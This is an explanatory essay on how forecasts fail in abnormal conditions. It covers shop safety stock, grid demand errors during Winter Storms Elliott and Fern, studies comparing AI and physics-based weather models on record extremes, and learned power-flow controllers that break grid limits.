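Chains similarly assume that forecast errors at different shops are independent when they keep safety stock in a central warehouse. If 100 shops each hold 66 spare lettuces, they hold 6,600 in total. If their errors are independent, a shared stock of 660 gives the same protection, because one shop's surplus offsets another's shortage. If a heatwave raises sales everywhere at once, the chain needs the full 6,600.

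The example also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which very large errors are very rare. They are more common in real sales, for example when shopping habits change in a pandemic, so 21% may be too low for an abnormal week. But the example also leaves out emergency orders. A shop that can borrow stock from a nearby branch or pay for an extra delivery will run out less often than the formula predicts.

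Faster restocking also lets the shop hold less stock. If the lead time drops from four days to one, the shop needs only 33 lettuces even with the older, less accurate forecast, which is the same saving as halving the forecast error. But the shop then relies on daily deliveries, and if the lead time returns to four days, its risk rises to the same 21%.

A shop with both the better forecast and the one-day lead time would hold about 16 lettuces. Losing either improvement would raise the risk of a shortfall to 21%, and losing both would raise it to 34%. Short lead times still limit the harm from a bad forecast, because the average shortfall is half as large with a one-day lead time as with four days, and another delivery can arrive the next day.

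### The case for holding less

Safety stock costs more for food than for most goods because food spoils. Suppose a shop sells sandwiches that last one day and accepts a 5% risk of running out. If its daily forecast error is 20 sandwiches, it throws away about 33 a day on average. A forecast with half the error cuts the waste to about 17, with the same risk of running out. The shop makes this saving every day, whether or not the forecast ever fails.

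Better forecasts can also help a shop notice trouble sooner. Suppose a shop sells 30 more lettuces than it forecast. If its forecasts have an error of 20, a surprise at least that large would happen about one day in 15, so nobody would pay much attention. With an error of 10, it would happen by chance only about one day in 740, so the buyer could call the supplier that afternoon, while there were still lettuces on the shelf. The warning works less well once the shelf is empty, because tills record only what people buy and a shortage can look like weak demand.

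In the lettuce example, the new model leaves the shop's customers with a smaller total shortage than the old method as long as its error returns to 20 for less than about 10% of deliveries. The old method, with 66 lettuces, leaves customers short by an average of 0.84 lettuces per delivery. The new model, with 33 lettuces, leaves them short by an average of 0.42 while it works and 4.6 when its error is back at 20.

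That average favours the new model, but it doesn't show when and where the shortages occur. Under the old method, they are scattered, so a customer who finds no lettuce can try another shop nearby. When the new model's forecast fails, shortages occur in the same few weeks, and a nearby shop that uses the same model may run out too.

Companies can also keep some of the old stock as protection. For the four-day lead time, the choices are:

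| Lettuces held | Risk while the error is 10 | Risk if the error returns to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 5% | 21% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 66 | 0.05% | 5% |

Holding 50 lettuces gives up about half of the saving in stock and roughly halves the risk after a failure. Whether a company does this depends partly on who bears the losses. The shop pays for every unsold lettuce itself and sees that cost in its accounts each week, but it shares the harm from a rare shortage with its customers, so it has less reason to hold the extra 17.

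## How far do demand forecasts miss in abnormal conditions?

Many American grid operators aim to keep the error in their short-term demand forecasts to about 3% or less. PJM met that target for its daily peak on each of the first 22 days of December 2022. On the 23rd, as a severe winter storm arrived, demand peaked at 136,010 megawatts (MW) against a forecast of about 127,000. The usual measure of such a miss is

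*percentage error = |forecast − actual| ÷ actual × 100*

which gives about 7%. Anyone who had sized PJM's reserves from the previous three weeks of errors, as the shop with the lettuces sized its safety stock, would have held too little for that evening.

### Why rare days are harder to forecast

A model fitted to past demand needs past days that resemble the one it is forecasting, and very cold days are rare. After Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, ERCOT said forecasters had very few examples of how severe cold affects demand for tuning their models, according to Bloomberg News' *US Power Grids Aren’t Good at Forecasting Cold. That’s a Big Problem* (2022). *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), the official investigation by FERC and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that most of the operators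 it covered had fitted their models to only three years of demand. One of them faced temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and its three years of data included nothing similar.

A hypothetical town illustrates how forecasts can miss when the weather is outside the range of past data. Its electricity demand has been 1,000 MW at 5°C, 1,100 MW at 0°C and 1,200 MW at −5°C, the coldest day on record. A storm then brings −15°C, backup heaters come on, and demand reaches 1,600 MW. A straight line through the old data predicts 1,400 MW, which is 12.5% too low. A method that uses the most similar past day, the one at −5°C, predicts 1,200 MW, which is 25% too low. Some machine-learning models, such as decision trees, would make the same mistake, because they average demand from past days and so cannot predict more than the highest demand in their data.

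In severe cold, homes with heat pumps have to rely on backup electric resistance heaters. At −23°C, such a home can use up to four times as much electricity in an hour as it does at freezing point. An engineer who knew how many homes had these heaters could allow for them, but a model fitted to three mild winters cannot capture their effect.

People can also change their behaviour while the weather stays ordinary. In the lockdowns of spring 2020 temperatures were well within the range of past data, but offices were empty and people who would have been at work were cooking and heating at home. Grocers, too, could learn little from the previous year's flour sales about what shoppers would buy that spring. More years of data would not have helped much in either case, because none of those years included a lockdown.

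### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott combined several of these difficulties when it crossed the eastern United States over the Christmas weekend of 2022. In some places the temperature fell by more than 20°C in a day, and heaters that normally switch on and off ran continuously. PJM's demand rose through the day on 23 December, a pattern more typical of summer. Most operators had also expected demand to fall over the holiday, as it usually does, but it did not fall in the cold.

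FERC and NERC compared eight operators' forecasts of peak demand on 23 and 24 December with the actual peaks. Each operator had forecast each day's peak four times, from four days ahead to one day ahead, and only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for the 23rd and 8.51% for the 24th, or 9.88% overall, and the forecasts generally improved as the day approached. A day earlier in Texas, which has a separate grid, demand had exceeded ERCOT's expectations by 6,500 MW. Bloomberg News put the errors of both ERCOT and PJM at about 10%, but the figures in PJM's later review support only the 7% given above.

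Inaccurate weather forecasts explain part of the error. When some operators later reran their models with the actual temperatures, the results were still wrong. FERC and NERC also point to changes in how customers behaved and to growth in demand that the models had not included.

According to the investigation, forecasts relied heavily on similar past days. Duke Energy, which serves much of North and South Carolina, told its regulator that the industry's forecasting models "look backwards in time" for similar circumstances, and that no similar December day existed. That description fits machine-learning models, but it also fits manual comparison with old demand charts, so Elliott is good evidence about forecasts built on past data and much weaker evidence about AI.

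### Forecasts or power plants?

Six utilities in the south-east deliberately cut a total of more than 5,400 MW of customer demand during the storm, the largest such disconnection ever recorded on the eastern grid. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of power plant capacity was unexpectedly offline. Mechanical and electrical faults accounted for 41% of the failures by capacity, freezing for 31% and fuel problems for 24%.

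Plant failures did more of the damage than errors in the demand forecasts. This is clearest at PJM, although it avoided blackouts. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), it began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of capacity. If all of that had worked, demand of 136,010 MW would have left about 22,000 MW to spare. But by the next morning's peak, about 47,000 MW of PJM's plants were unavailable, far more than the failures PJM had allowed for.

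PJM misjudged supply by far more than demand. Before the storm, it had asked plant owners for their plants' minimum operating temperatures and used them in its plans. Across the whole storm area, over 75% of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures above the owner's documented minimum. PJM had little or no notice in 92% of the cases where a PJM plant failed to perform.

The causes are harder to separate in the places that had blackouts, because a low forecast and a failed plant make each other worse. A utility that expects less demand starts fewer plants, so it has less spare capacity when one of them fails. In Kentucky, for example, the utilities LG&E and KU told the state's attorney general that demand on the 23rd was far above their projection, and that three of their generating units were offline because nobody had expected to need them. Yet the Kentucky Public Service Commission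 (2023), drawing on the federal investigation and the utilities' own report, attributes the blackouts to plants that failed or ran below full output, curtailed imports, and the withdrawal of emergency capacity shared by a group of neighbouring utilities, and does not list the forecast as a cause.

South Carolina's Office of Regulatory Staff reached a different view of Duke's blackouts, which affected more than 500,000 customers. It named Duke's serious underestimate of demand as one of five causes, and criticised Duke for failing to update the forecast or adjust its supply plans. Duke disputed several of the findings and said it had bought extra power where it expected reserves to fall short. Another cause was the failure of ordinary software that was meant to rotate the outages automatically among neighbourhoods. Staff had to restore power by hand, and outages that Duke had told customers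 would last 30 to 60 minutes went on for hours.

Neighbouring utilities couldn't help much, because most of them had also underestimated demand and were losing plants at the same time. Operators had relied on a single best guess for demand, with an allowance for losing one or two plants, which left them too exposed. FERC and NERC recommend that they plan several days ahead for a wider range of outcomes, covering demand, plant failures, fuel and the condition of their neighbours.

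### Winter Storm Fern

The next test after Elliott was Winter Storm Fern, which reached PJM on 23 January 2026 and brought cold that lasted until the end of the month. PJM's average demand over ten days was 5.6% higher than in any earlier ten-day period, according to a presentation for PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026, *Winter Storm Fern*). Conditions were again outside the range of the models' past data, but this time PJM's forecast was too high.

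On 22 January PJM predicted a record winter peak of 147,347 MW for the morning of the 27th. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) defends the forecast as reasonable at the time. The winter record, set a year earlier, was 144,000 MW, demand had grown since, and forecasters expected deeper cold. But the wind-adjusted temperature on the 27th was 6°F (about 3°C) warmer than predicted. Demand never rose above 140,049 MW during the storm, so the forecast was at least 7,300 MW, or 5%, too high.

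Schools and offices were also closed. PJM must publish its forecast for the next day by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., too late for the forecast and only hours before the morning peak begins at 7 a.m. PJM could try to predict closures, but it says that they depend on local judgement, that no common data source records them, and that remote working has made them more frequent.

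| PJM | Elliott, December 2022 | Fern, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | About 127,000 MW, for 23 December | 147,347 MW, for 27 January |
| Actual demand | 136,010 MW | At most 140,049 MW |
| Error | About 9,000 MW too low | At least 7,300 MW too high |
| Plants out for lack of fuel, at the peak | About 9,500 MW | About 1,600 MW |
| Plants out with equipment faults, at the peak | 28,000 MW | 18,000 MW |

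The two errors are not directly comparable, because PJM made the Fern forecast five days ahead and the Elliott forecast the day before. A forecast that far ahead mattered in January because companies buy natural gas for a whole weekend in advance. PJM therefore had to choose its gas plants by 9 a.m. on Friday the 23rd for the period until Tuesday morning. If it had waited for a better forecast, some plants would have had no gas.

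Early commitment of this kind is the clearest change since Elliott. Romero Luna credits PJM's more cautious approach with the sharp drop in fuel-related outages. The approach was expensive, with PJM paying plants $805 million in "uplift" over ten days to cover costs that market prices did not. The high demand forecast was only one reason for the bill. PJM was also worried about gas supplies and about plants that could not start in deep cold. The extra capacity was of some use on 24 January, when PJM sold emergency power to the neighbouring grid operator in the Midwest.

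Fern is therefore evidence of better preparation, but only weak evidence of better forecasting. PJM's average error across all hours of January 2026 was only 1.73% (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*), but that average gives quiet days as much weight as the storm. Enverus, which sells a competing forecast, puts PJM's day-ahead error in the last week of the month at 3.89%, more than twice that average. An Energy Central post, a weak source, suggests that demand in Texas was also below forecast during Fern because cloud kept temperatures up.

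### Models that adapt

If a model goes wrong because conditions have changed, an obvious remedy is to let it learn from its latest errors. In a simple adaptive model, the software adds a correction to each day's forecast. At the end of the day it compares the uncorrected forecast with actual demand and moves the correction part of the way towards the difference. If it moves 30% of the way each day, then after a lasting change

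*remaining error after n days = initial error × 0.7ⁿ*

Suppose a lockdown cuts demand by 10% overnight and demand stays at the new level. The forecast error falls to 3.4% after three days and to 0.8% after a week. The software adjusts well to a lasting change like this without needing information about why demand fell.

The adaptive model does much worse in a short storm. Suppose demand is 10% above the uncorrected forecast for two days and then returns to normal. The model misses by 10% on the first day, because it has no data from the storm yet, and by 7% on the second. On the third day it still adds a correction of 5.1%, so its forecast is too high. Over the whole episode, its errors add up to more than those of a model that never adapted. An operator might accept this, since overestimating demand usually costs money while underestimating it can cause blackouts. A faster correction would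 reduce the error on the second day but increase it on the third.

A better design would keep a separate correction for cold days and retain it until the next cold spell. PJM's winter suggests that experience of this kind may help. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026), a review of the cold spell of 12–16 December 2025, lists demand modelling among the challenges and notes that this was the season's first cold weather. After the next spell it reviewed, on 16–21 January, PJM reported no significant challenges. The models or the staff may have learned from December, or the weather forecasts may have been better, since temperatures in December were lower than predicted.

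Developers train general time-series models on data from many unrelated fields, which contains far more sudden jumps and collapses than any one grid's records. This should help a model detect that something has changed, but the data doesn't include local facts such as how many homes in Tennessee have backup heaters.

### Did learned models miss by more?

The operators' reviews were written for other purposes and mostly compare forecasts with actual demand, so it is not possible to tell from these storms whether learned models did worse than simpler methods. A fair test would run both on the same storm, with the same weather forecast and historical data, and would include a storm colder than any in that data.

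Enverus reports that its day-ahead error in the last week of January 2026 was 1.83%, less than half of PJM's. The company is advertising its product, and one week is a small sample that it could have chosen after the event. Even if the figures are right, they show only that a better forecast of Fern's aftermath was possible, not how much of the advantage came from the demand model and how much from a better weather forecast.

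There is slightly more evidence about human judgement. During Winter Storm Elliott, some operators adjusted their forecasts by hand to make them more realistic. LG&E/KU and the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper added a margin to their forecasts to allow for error, and they had the smallest errors of the eight operators on 24 December. Both still had to cut off customers during the storm.

An adder raises every forecast, so it looks like better forecasting whenever demand turns out high. During Fern, it would have increased PJM's error. An adder is useful as a reserve, because a shortage does more harm than a surplus, and it would be clearer to keep it separate from the forecast. Otherwise, a later user may add a second margin to a forecast that already contains one, or the forecasting staff may remove the margin to improve their accuracy.

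From my reading of the physics and the arithmetic, I would favour a learned model for conditions within the range of its data, and a simpler model, or a person who knows about the heaters, outside that range.

### Britain's margin notices

An operator can act on a forecast that it knows may be wrong by calling for reserves. On the evening of Sunday 8 November 2026, Britain's National Energy System Operator (Neso) issued an "electricity margin notice" for the next morning, Eastern Eye reports. Winds were weak across Europe, and Neso forecast a shortfall of 1,388 MW between 6 and 11 a.m.

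The shortfall was in the reserve that Neso wanted to hold. Suppose an operator expects demand of 40,000 MW and wants 3,000 MW in reserve, but expects only 41,612 MW of supply. It is 1,388 MW short of its target but still has 1,612 MW more than it expects customers to need. Neso called the notice routine and precautionary, and said customers' supplies were not at risk.

Companies responded by offering more capacity, and Neso cut the forecast shortfall to 500 MW before dawn and later to 200 MW. It cancelled the notice shortly after 9 a.m. The notice was meant to bring in extra supply, so the fall from 1,388 MW to 200 MW is not evidence of a forecasting error, and nothing in the episode points to a failure of AI. Some of the fall may also have come from better information about wind and demand as the morning approached, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

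Later notices had a different cause. IBTimes UK's *Great Britain Gets Three Days of Electricity Margin Notices for First Time* describes notices for 24, 25 and 26 November, when the country as a whole had 7,000 to 8,000 MW to spare. Maintenance had roughly halved the capacity of the lines between northern and southern Scotland, so wind power in the north could not reach customers further south, and a more accurate demand forecast would not have changed that. For the 26th, Neso first forecast a shortfall of 3,180 MW lasting 14 hours. By the afternoon it had reduced this to 900 MW over four hours, and it cancelled the last notice at 4:58 p.m. By then it had issued a record 11 notices in 2026.

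## Do AI weather models fail on record-breaking weather?

Errors in a weather forecast carry over into electricity demand forecasts based on it, as happened at PJM in January 2026. Farmers who time their sowing by the rains rely on weather forecasts more directly, and freight companies use storm forecasts to decide which ports and roads to avoid. AI models now produce some of these forecasts, and in 2026 researchers published conflicting results on how well they predict weather more extreme than any in their training data.

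### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between cells. It uses the same equations at 45°C as at 25°C, so they still apply when temperatures break a record.

An AI weather model learns from a long series of "analyses", each an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. As Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the model learns to get from one analysis to the next. To forecast a week ahead, it repeats this short step many times, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Many AI models learn from the same archive, ERA5, in which ECMWF reconstructed decades of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

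Both kinds of model can produce a single forecast or an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 10 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed 40°C, the forecast chance of exceeding 40°C is 20%.

ECMWF runs AI and physics-based models side by side. It put AIFS Single, an AI model that produces one forecast at a time, into operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). It later added AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts. By ECMWF's figures, AIFS ENS runs more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both AI models and the physics-based system, and stopped running experimental AI models from outside developers. It tentatively planned a third version of each AI model for the last quarter of 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

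### The evidence of failure

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models that each produce a single forecast (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For every land cell on a global grid and every calendar month, they took the most extreme temperatures and wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 as the records. In 2020 the weather broke heat records 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times. These totals count each cell and time separately, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands.

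Across all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the actual records were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if that record loosely limited what they could predict. Results for 2018 were similar.

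Zhang and colleagues argue that the AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, and they expect AI ensembles trained on the same data to struggle similarly. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the team is now testing that expectation. In a press release from KIT (2026), Zhang's university in Germany, his co-author Sebastian Engelke concludes that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

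Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data, about a quarter, but kept the strong storms. All three versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well.

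The team then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones, in which pressure falls below 970 hPa. The versions trained on strong storms followed the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. The version trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in its tropical training data, that version predicted that the storm would weaken.

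Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin harmed the model's forecasts much less, so the model could apply what it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because they work differently from tropical cyclones.

### Why an average understates extremes

Two studies from October 2026 dispute the conclusion that AI models cannot predict records: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the record*. Developers usually train single-forecast models to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. This average will understate events selected for being extreme.

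Suppose that, given this morning's weather, five temperatures are equally likely tomorrow afternoon: 34, 36, 38, 40 and 42°C. The local record is 39°C. A forecast of 38°C, the average, has an expected squared error of 8, compared with 12 for a forecast of 40°C, so training favours 38°C. Over many such days, the 38°C forecast is too high as often as it is too low.

If a researcher looks only at the days that broke the record, the temperature was either 40 or 42°C, or 41°C on average, and the forecast seems 3°C too low. On days that broke the record by more than 2°C, it seems 4°C too low. In general,

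*average error on the selected days = average forecast − average outcome on the selected days*

and for a given forecast, a stricter selection can only raise the average outcome or leave it unchanged. The error therefore grows with the margin even though the model has no cap. The model also never predicts a record, because 38°C is below 39°C, although two such days in five will break it. A good ensemble would show a 40% chance of a record.

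This explains the missing records and the growing errors, but not why HRES did better. Suppose a physics-based run has the same information and produces one of the five temperatures at random. It predicts records as often as they occur, but its result is unrelated to the temperature that then occurs, so its forecasts for record-breaking days also average 38°C. Its typical (root-mean-square) error on those days is 4.2°C, compared with 3.2°C for the constant forecast of 38°C. HRES therefore needed better information or an easier test to beat the average.

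The test certainly mattered. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which is also HRES's starting point. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same data. For heat records in ERA5, the typical errors two days ahead were:

| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
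|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C |

For record heat, which model performs best depends on the dataset used to check the forecasts. Neither dataset is neutral, because the AI models were trained on ERA5 and HRES starts from the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, checking all of them against the same reference. HRES again performed best, but that reference was the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had the smallest error against both datasets, so the original finding holds up better for wind than for heat.

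Averaging does not explain the result of the cyclone experiment either. It would smooth the forecasts of every version of FourCastNet, but only the version trained without strong cyclones failed so badly.

It does matter to anyone who uses AIFS Single, because ECMWF trained at least the version released in August 2025 on squared error. A muted forecast may still contain useful information. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), which found that single AI forecasts often gave more information about extremes than HRES after both had the same statistical recalibration. But the recalibration used the same data as the evaluation, so a working forecaster might not get the full gain.

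### Testing whole ensembles

Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two Google AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast. They used forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead, on a grid with cells about 28 km across at the equator. They counted a temperature in the operational analysis as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 ERA5 maximum for that place, month and hour.

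Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, every physics-based member forecast too low a temperature even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave the actual temperature a substantial probability.

A standard statistical correction can close much of this gap. The physics-based ensemble was overconfident, meaning its forecasts were too similar to one another, and it erred mostly on the cool side. When Wessel and colleagues applied a correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the ensemble's misses fell to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2's. Weather services routinely make such corrections, so the uncorrected figure overstates the risk to their users.

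A wider ensemble catches more records but also predicts more that never happen. After the correction, the physics-based ensemble predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted them at almost exactly the right rate. The Brier score penalises both missed records and false alarms. For records three days ahead, the correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%, while WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's.

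Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast) on heat, cold and wind in 2022, two to ten days ahead. Their main score considers only the range beyond the record:

*score = sum over all temperatures z above the record of (forecast chance of staying at or below z − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the temperature stayed at or below z and 0 if it went higher. Strictly, the sum is an integral, and for cold records it covers temperatures below the record. Lower scores are better. The score includes every day, so it penalises false alarms, in which a forecast gives a high chance of a record on a day that stays mild.

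Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, these leads shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better, but the small GenCast model was 29% worse.

The team then raised the threshold above the old record, in steps based on how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. The AI models' advantage for heat grew as the threshold rose. For wind, only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the physics-based ensemble throughout. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast lost their advantage at high thresholds and long lead times, and both were about 5% worse than the ensemble at ten days ahead with the threshold two standard deviations above the record.

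A model can score better without forecasting records better. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in score for heat, two days ahead, came from cases in which no record was broken. When a record was broken, its overall error was about 3% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are still valuable to a grid operator, who might otherwise pay power plants to stand by for a heatwave that doesn't come.

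The results for record cold are more encouraging for events like Winter Storm Elliott. When temperatures fell more than two standard deviations below the old record, WeatherNext 2 did better than the physics-based ensemble, with a score about half as large (lower is better). However, there were only 203 such cases, and many probably came from the same few cold spells.

### How far the results reach

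Both tests cover only 2022, and Wessel and colleagues looked only at temperature. The growing lead for heat is based on very few events, because only 28 cases passed the highest threshold in the main comparison. Since then, ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its physics-based ensemble and, in 2026, removed the separate HRES forecast, which duplicated one of the ensemble's members.

The choice of reference data affects these results too. In the comparison by Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When scored against ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

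Weather stations provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of heat records, meaning that every forecast in the ensemble was too cool, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI models were still ahead, but by much less. Utilities need the temperature where their customers live, and a forecast for a whole grid cell cannot capture every local hot spot. The cells in Van Velthoven and colleagues' test were about 170 km across at the equator, so one cell could contain both a city and the cooler hills around it.

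Predicting a local record also does not prove that a model can extrapolate, because its training data may include similar weather from elsewhere. London's hottest day, for example, may resemble many days in Madrid. Sun and colleagues' one-basin experiments suggest that AI models can learn from such examples, and their main experiment shows what may happen when the training data contain no such example from anywhere.

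In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble. But it predicted peak winds that were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble's were closer to the operational analysis. A port relying on the AI forecast might close on the right day but secure its cranes for weaker winds than it gets.

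Averaging across the ensemble cannot explain the weak winds, because Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind in each member before averaging. The training data may be partly responsible, since ERA5 understates cyclone winds. The test included only cyclones that formed, so it could not measure false alarms.

Even where AI models forecast better, most of them still need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. AIFS ENS, for example, starts from an analysis that ECMWF produces by combining observations with a physics-based forecast. If that system stopped, AIFS ENS would have no up-to-date starting point for its next forecast. ECMWF is developing AI models that work directly from observations (Pinnington, 2026, *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*). These could eventually remove the dependence.

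Grid operators can also lose the benefit of an ensemble by using only its average. In the hypothetical town with backup heaters, demand was 1,200 MW at −5°C and 1,600 MW at −15°C. If half the members predict −5°C and half −15°C, the average is −10°C, which suggests demand of about 1,400 MW. An operator who plans for that has a 50% chance of being 200 MW short. Running the demand model once for each member would show this risk.

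## Can a learned controller keep a power grid within its limits?

An operator who prepares for 50 possible weather forecasts needs 50 plans for running the power plants. Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *GridSFM* that a conventional solver took 24 seconds to find the cheapest safe plan for a test model of the Texas grid, and 83 seconds after demand rose by less than 10%. At those speeds, computing 50 plans one after another would take 20 minutes, or more than an hour at the higher demand. A neural network that imitates the solver can produce a plan in a fraction of a second, but that plan may overload a power line.

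### What the solver works out

Engineers call this task "optimal power flow". It is the dispatch problem described earlier, with the same limits on plants and lines, but the solver also chooses each plant's voltage. At every bus (a junction where lines, plants or customers connect), the power arriving must equal the power leaving, and the voltage must stay within its permitted band. Including voltage makes the problem much harder. If losses are ignored,

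*flow along a line = V₁ × V₂ × sin(θ₁ − θ₂) ÷ x*

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, θ₁ and θ₂ are their phase angles (the timing of each voltage wave), and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Operators often use a simplified version that fixes the voltages and treats the flow as proportional to the difference in angle. It is quicker to solve, but its settings can break limits on the real grid.

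Researchers train a neural network to imitate a conventional solver by fitting it to many cases the solver has already solved. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) generated 55,000 patterns of demand for each of four test grids, with 57 to 793 buses. The networks' solutions cost within about 4% of the solver's. Networks that predicted the plants' settings and used a conventional power-flow calculation for the rest were 40 to 140 times faster than the solver, while those that predicted the voltage at every bus were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster.

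Bhan and colleagues warn that speed comparisons often time a neural network on a large batch of cases but a solver on one case at a time. They used their own network's answer as the solver's starting point, which reduced the typical number of solver steps from 232.5 to 69. Even from a perfect starting point, the solver needed 26 steps to confirm the answer.

### Accurate on average, over the limit

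In the earlier example of a city with two power lines, the cheapest plan imported 600 MW, the permitted maximum. The cheapest plan is often at a limit, because the solver adds cheap power until it reaches one. If a model's errors are equally likely to be high or low, it will exceed such a limit about half the time, however small the errors are. Engineers could train the model to target 590 MW instead. With a typical error of 5 MW, it would then exceed 600 MW in about 2% of cases, and the city would pay $400 an hour more for power from its own gas plant.

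A near-optimal cost can be misleading, because a controller can reach it with plans that break the grid's limits. In *ML-OPF-Bench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear model came within 0.003% of the lowest cost on a 300-bus grid while breaking network limits. Its average cost was slightly below the optimum, which is possible only if some of its plans were not allowed.

Short lines can also magnify small errors, because they have little reactance and the flow equation divides by it. Giraud and colleagues describe a line where a voltage error of 1% becomes a current error of about 50 times the grid's base unit.

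The set of permitted plans can also split into separate regions, so that a plant may safely produce 0–200 MW or 400–600 MW but nothing in between. As demand rises, the best output may jump from 200 to 400 MW. A neural network's output changes continuously, so at some level of demand it will recommend an unsafe output such as 300 MW.

Distribution shift makes all of this worse. Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, trained three kinds of network on demand within 10% of normal. DeepOPF predicts some settings and calculates the others, while the physics-informed network has the grid's equations built into its training. FSNet runs a search for permitted settings as part of each answer. The researchers tested each on 1,000 cases per scenario and counted the answers that met every limit:

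| Conditions | DeepOPF | Physics-informed network | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light demand | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Demand shifted between places | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy demand | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

The test grid has only 14 buses and approximates a small part of the American grid as it was in February 1962, so the percentages are weak evidence about a modern control room. But Liu and colleagues found a similar collapse on a 118-bus grid. Under heavy, congested conditions, the average error of their top-ranked network for the full problem rose from 0.3% to 87%.

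### Penalties during training

The simplest remedy is to make broken limits count against the network while it learns. Training then minimises

*average squared error + weight × average squared violation*

where the violation is zero if the answer is within the limit. This discourages violations without ruling them out, since training will accept a small overload if removing it would cause larger errors elsewhere. The penalty also covers only the cases in the training data. The physics-informed network in the table shows how little protection that can give in unfamiliar conditions.

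Liu and colleagues found that more training data generally made predictions more accurate but did not consistently reduce violations.

### Repairing the answer

A final calculation can check the controller's proposed settings before they reach the plants. Afrin and Ardakanian run a power-flow calculation, which works out the voltages and line flows those settings would produce. This is easier than solving optimal power flow because the settings are already chosen. If the result breaks a limit, the software calculates which changes would reduce the violation, adjusts the settings and checks again, up to 40 times.

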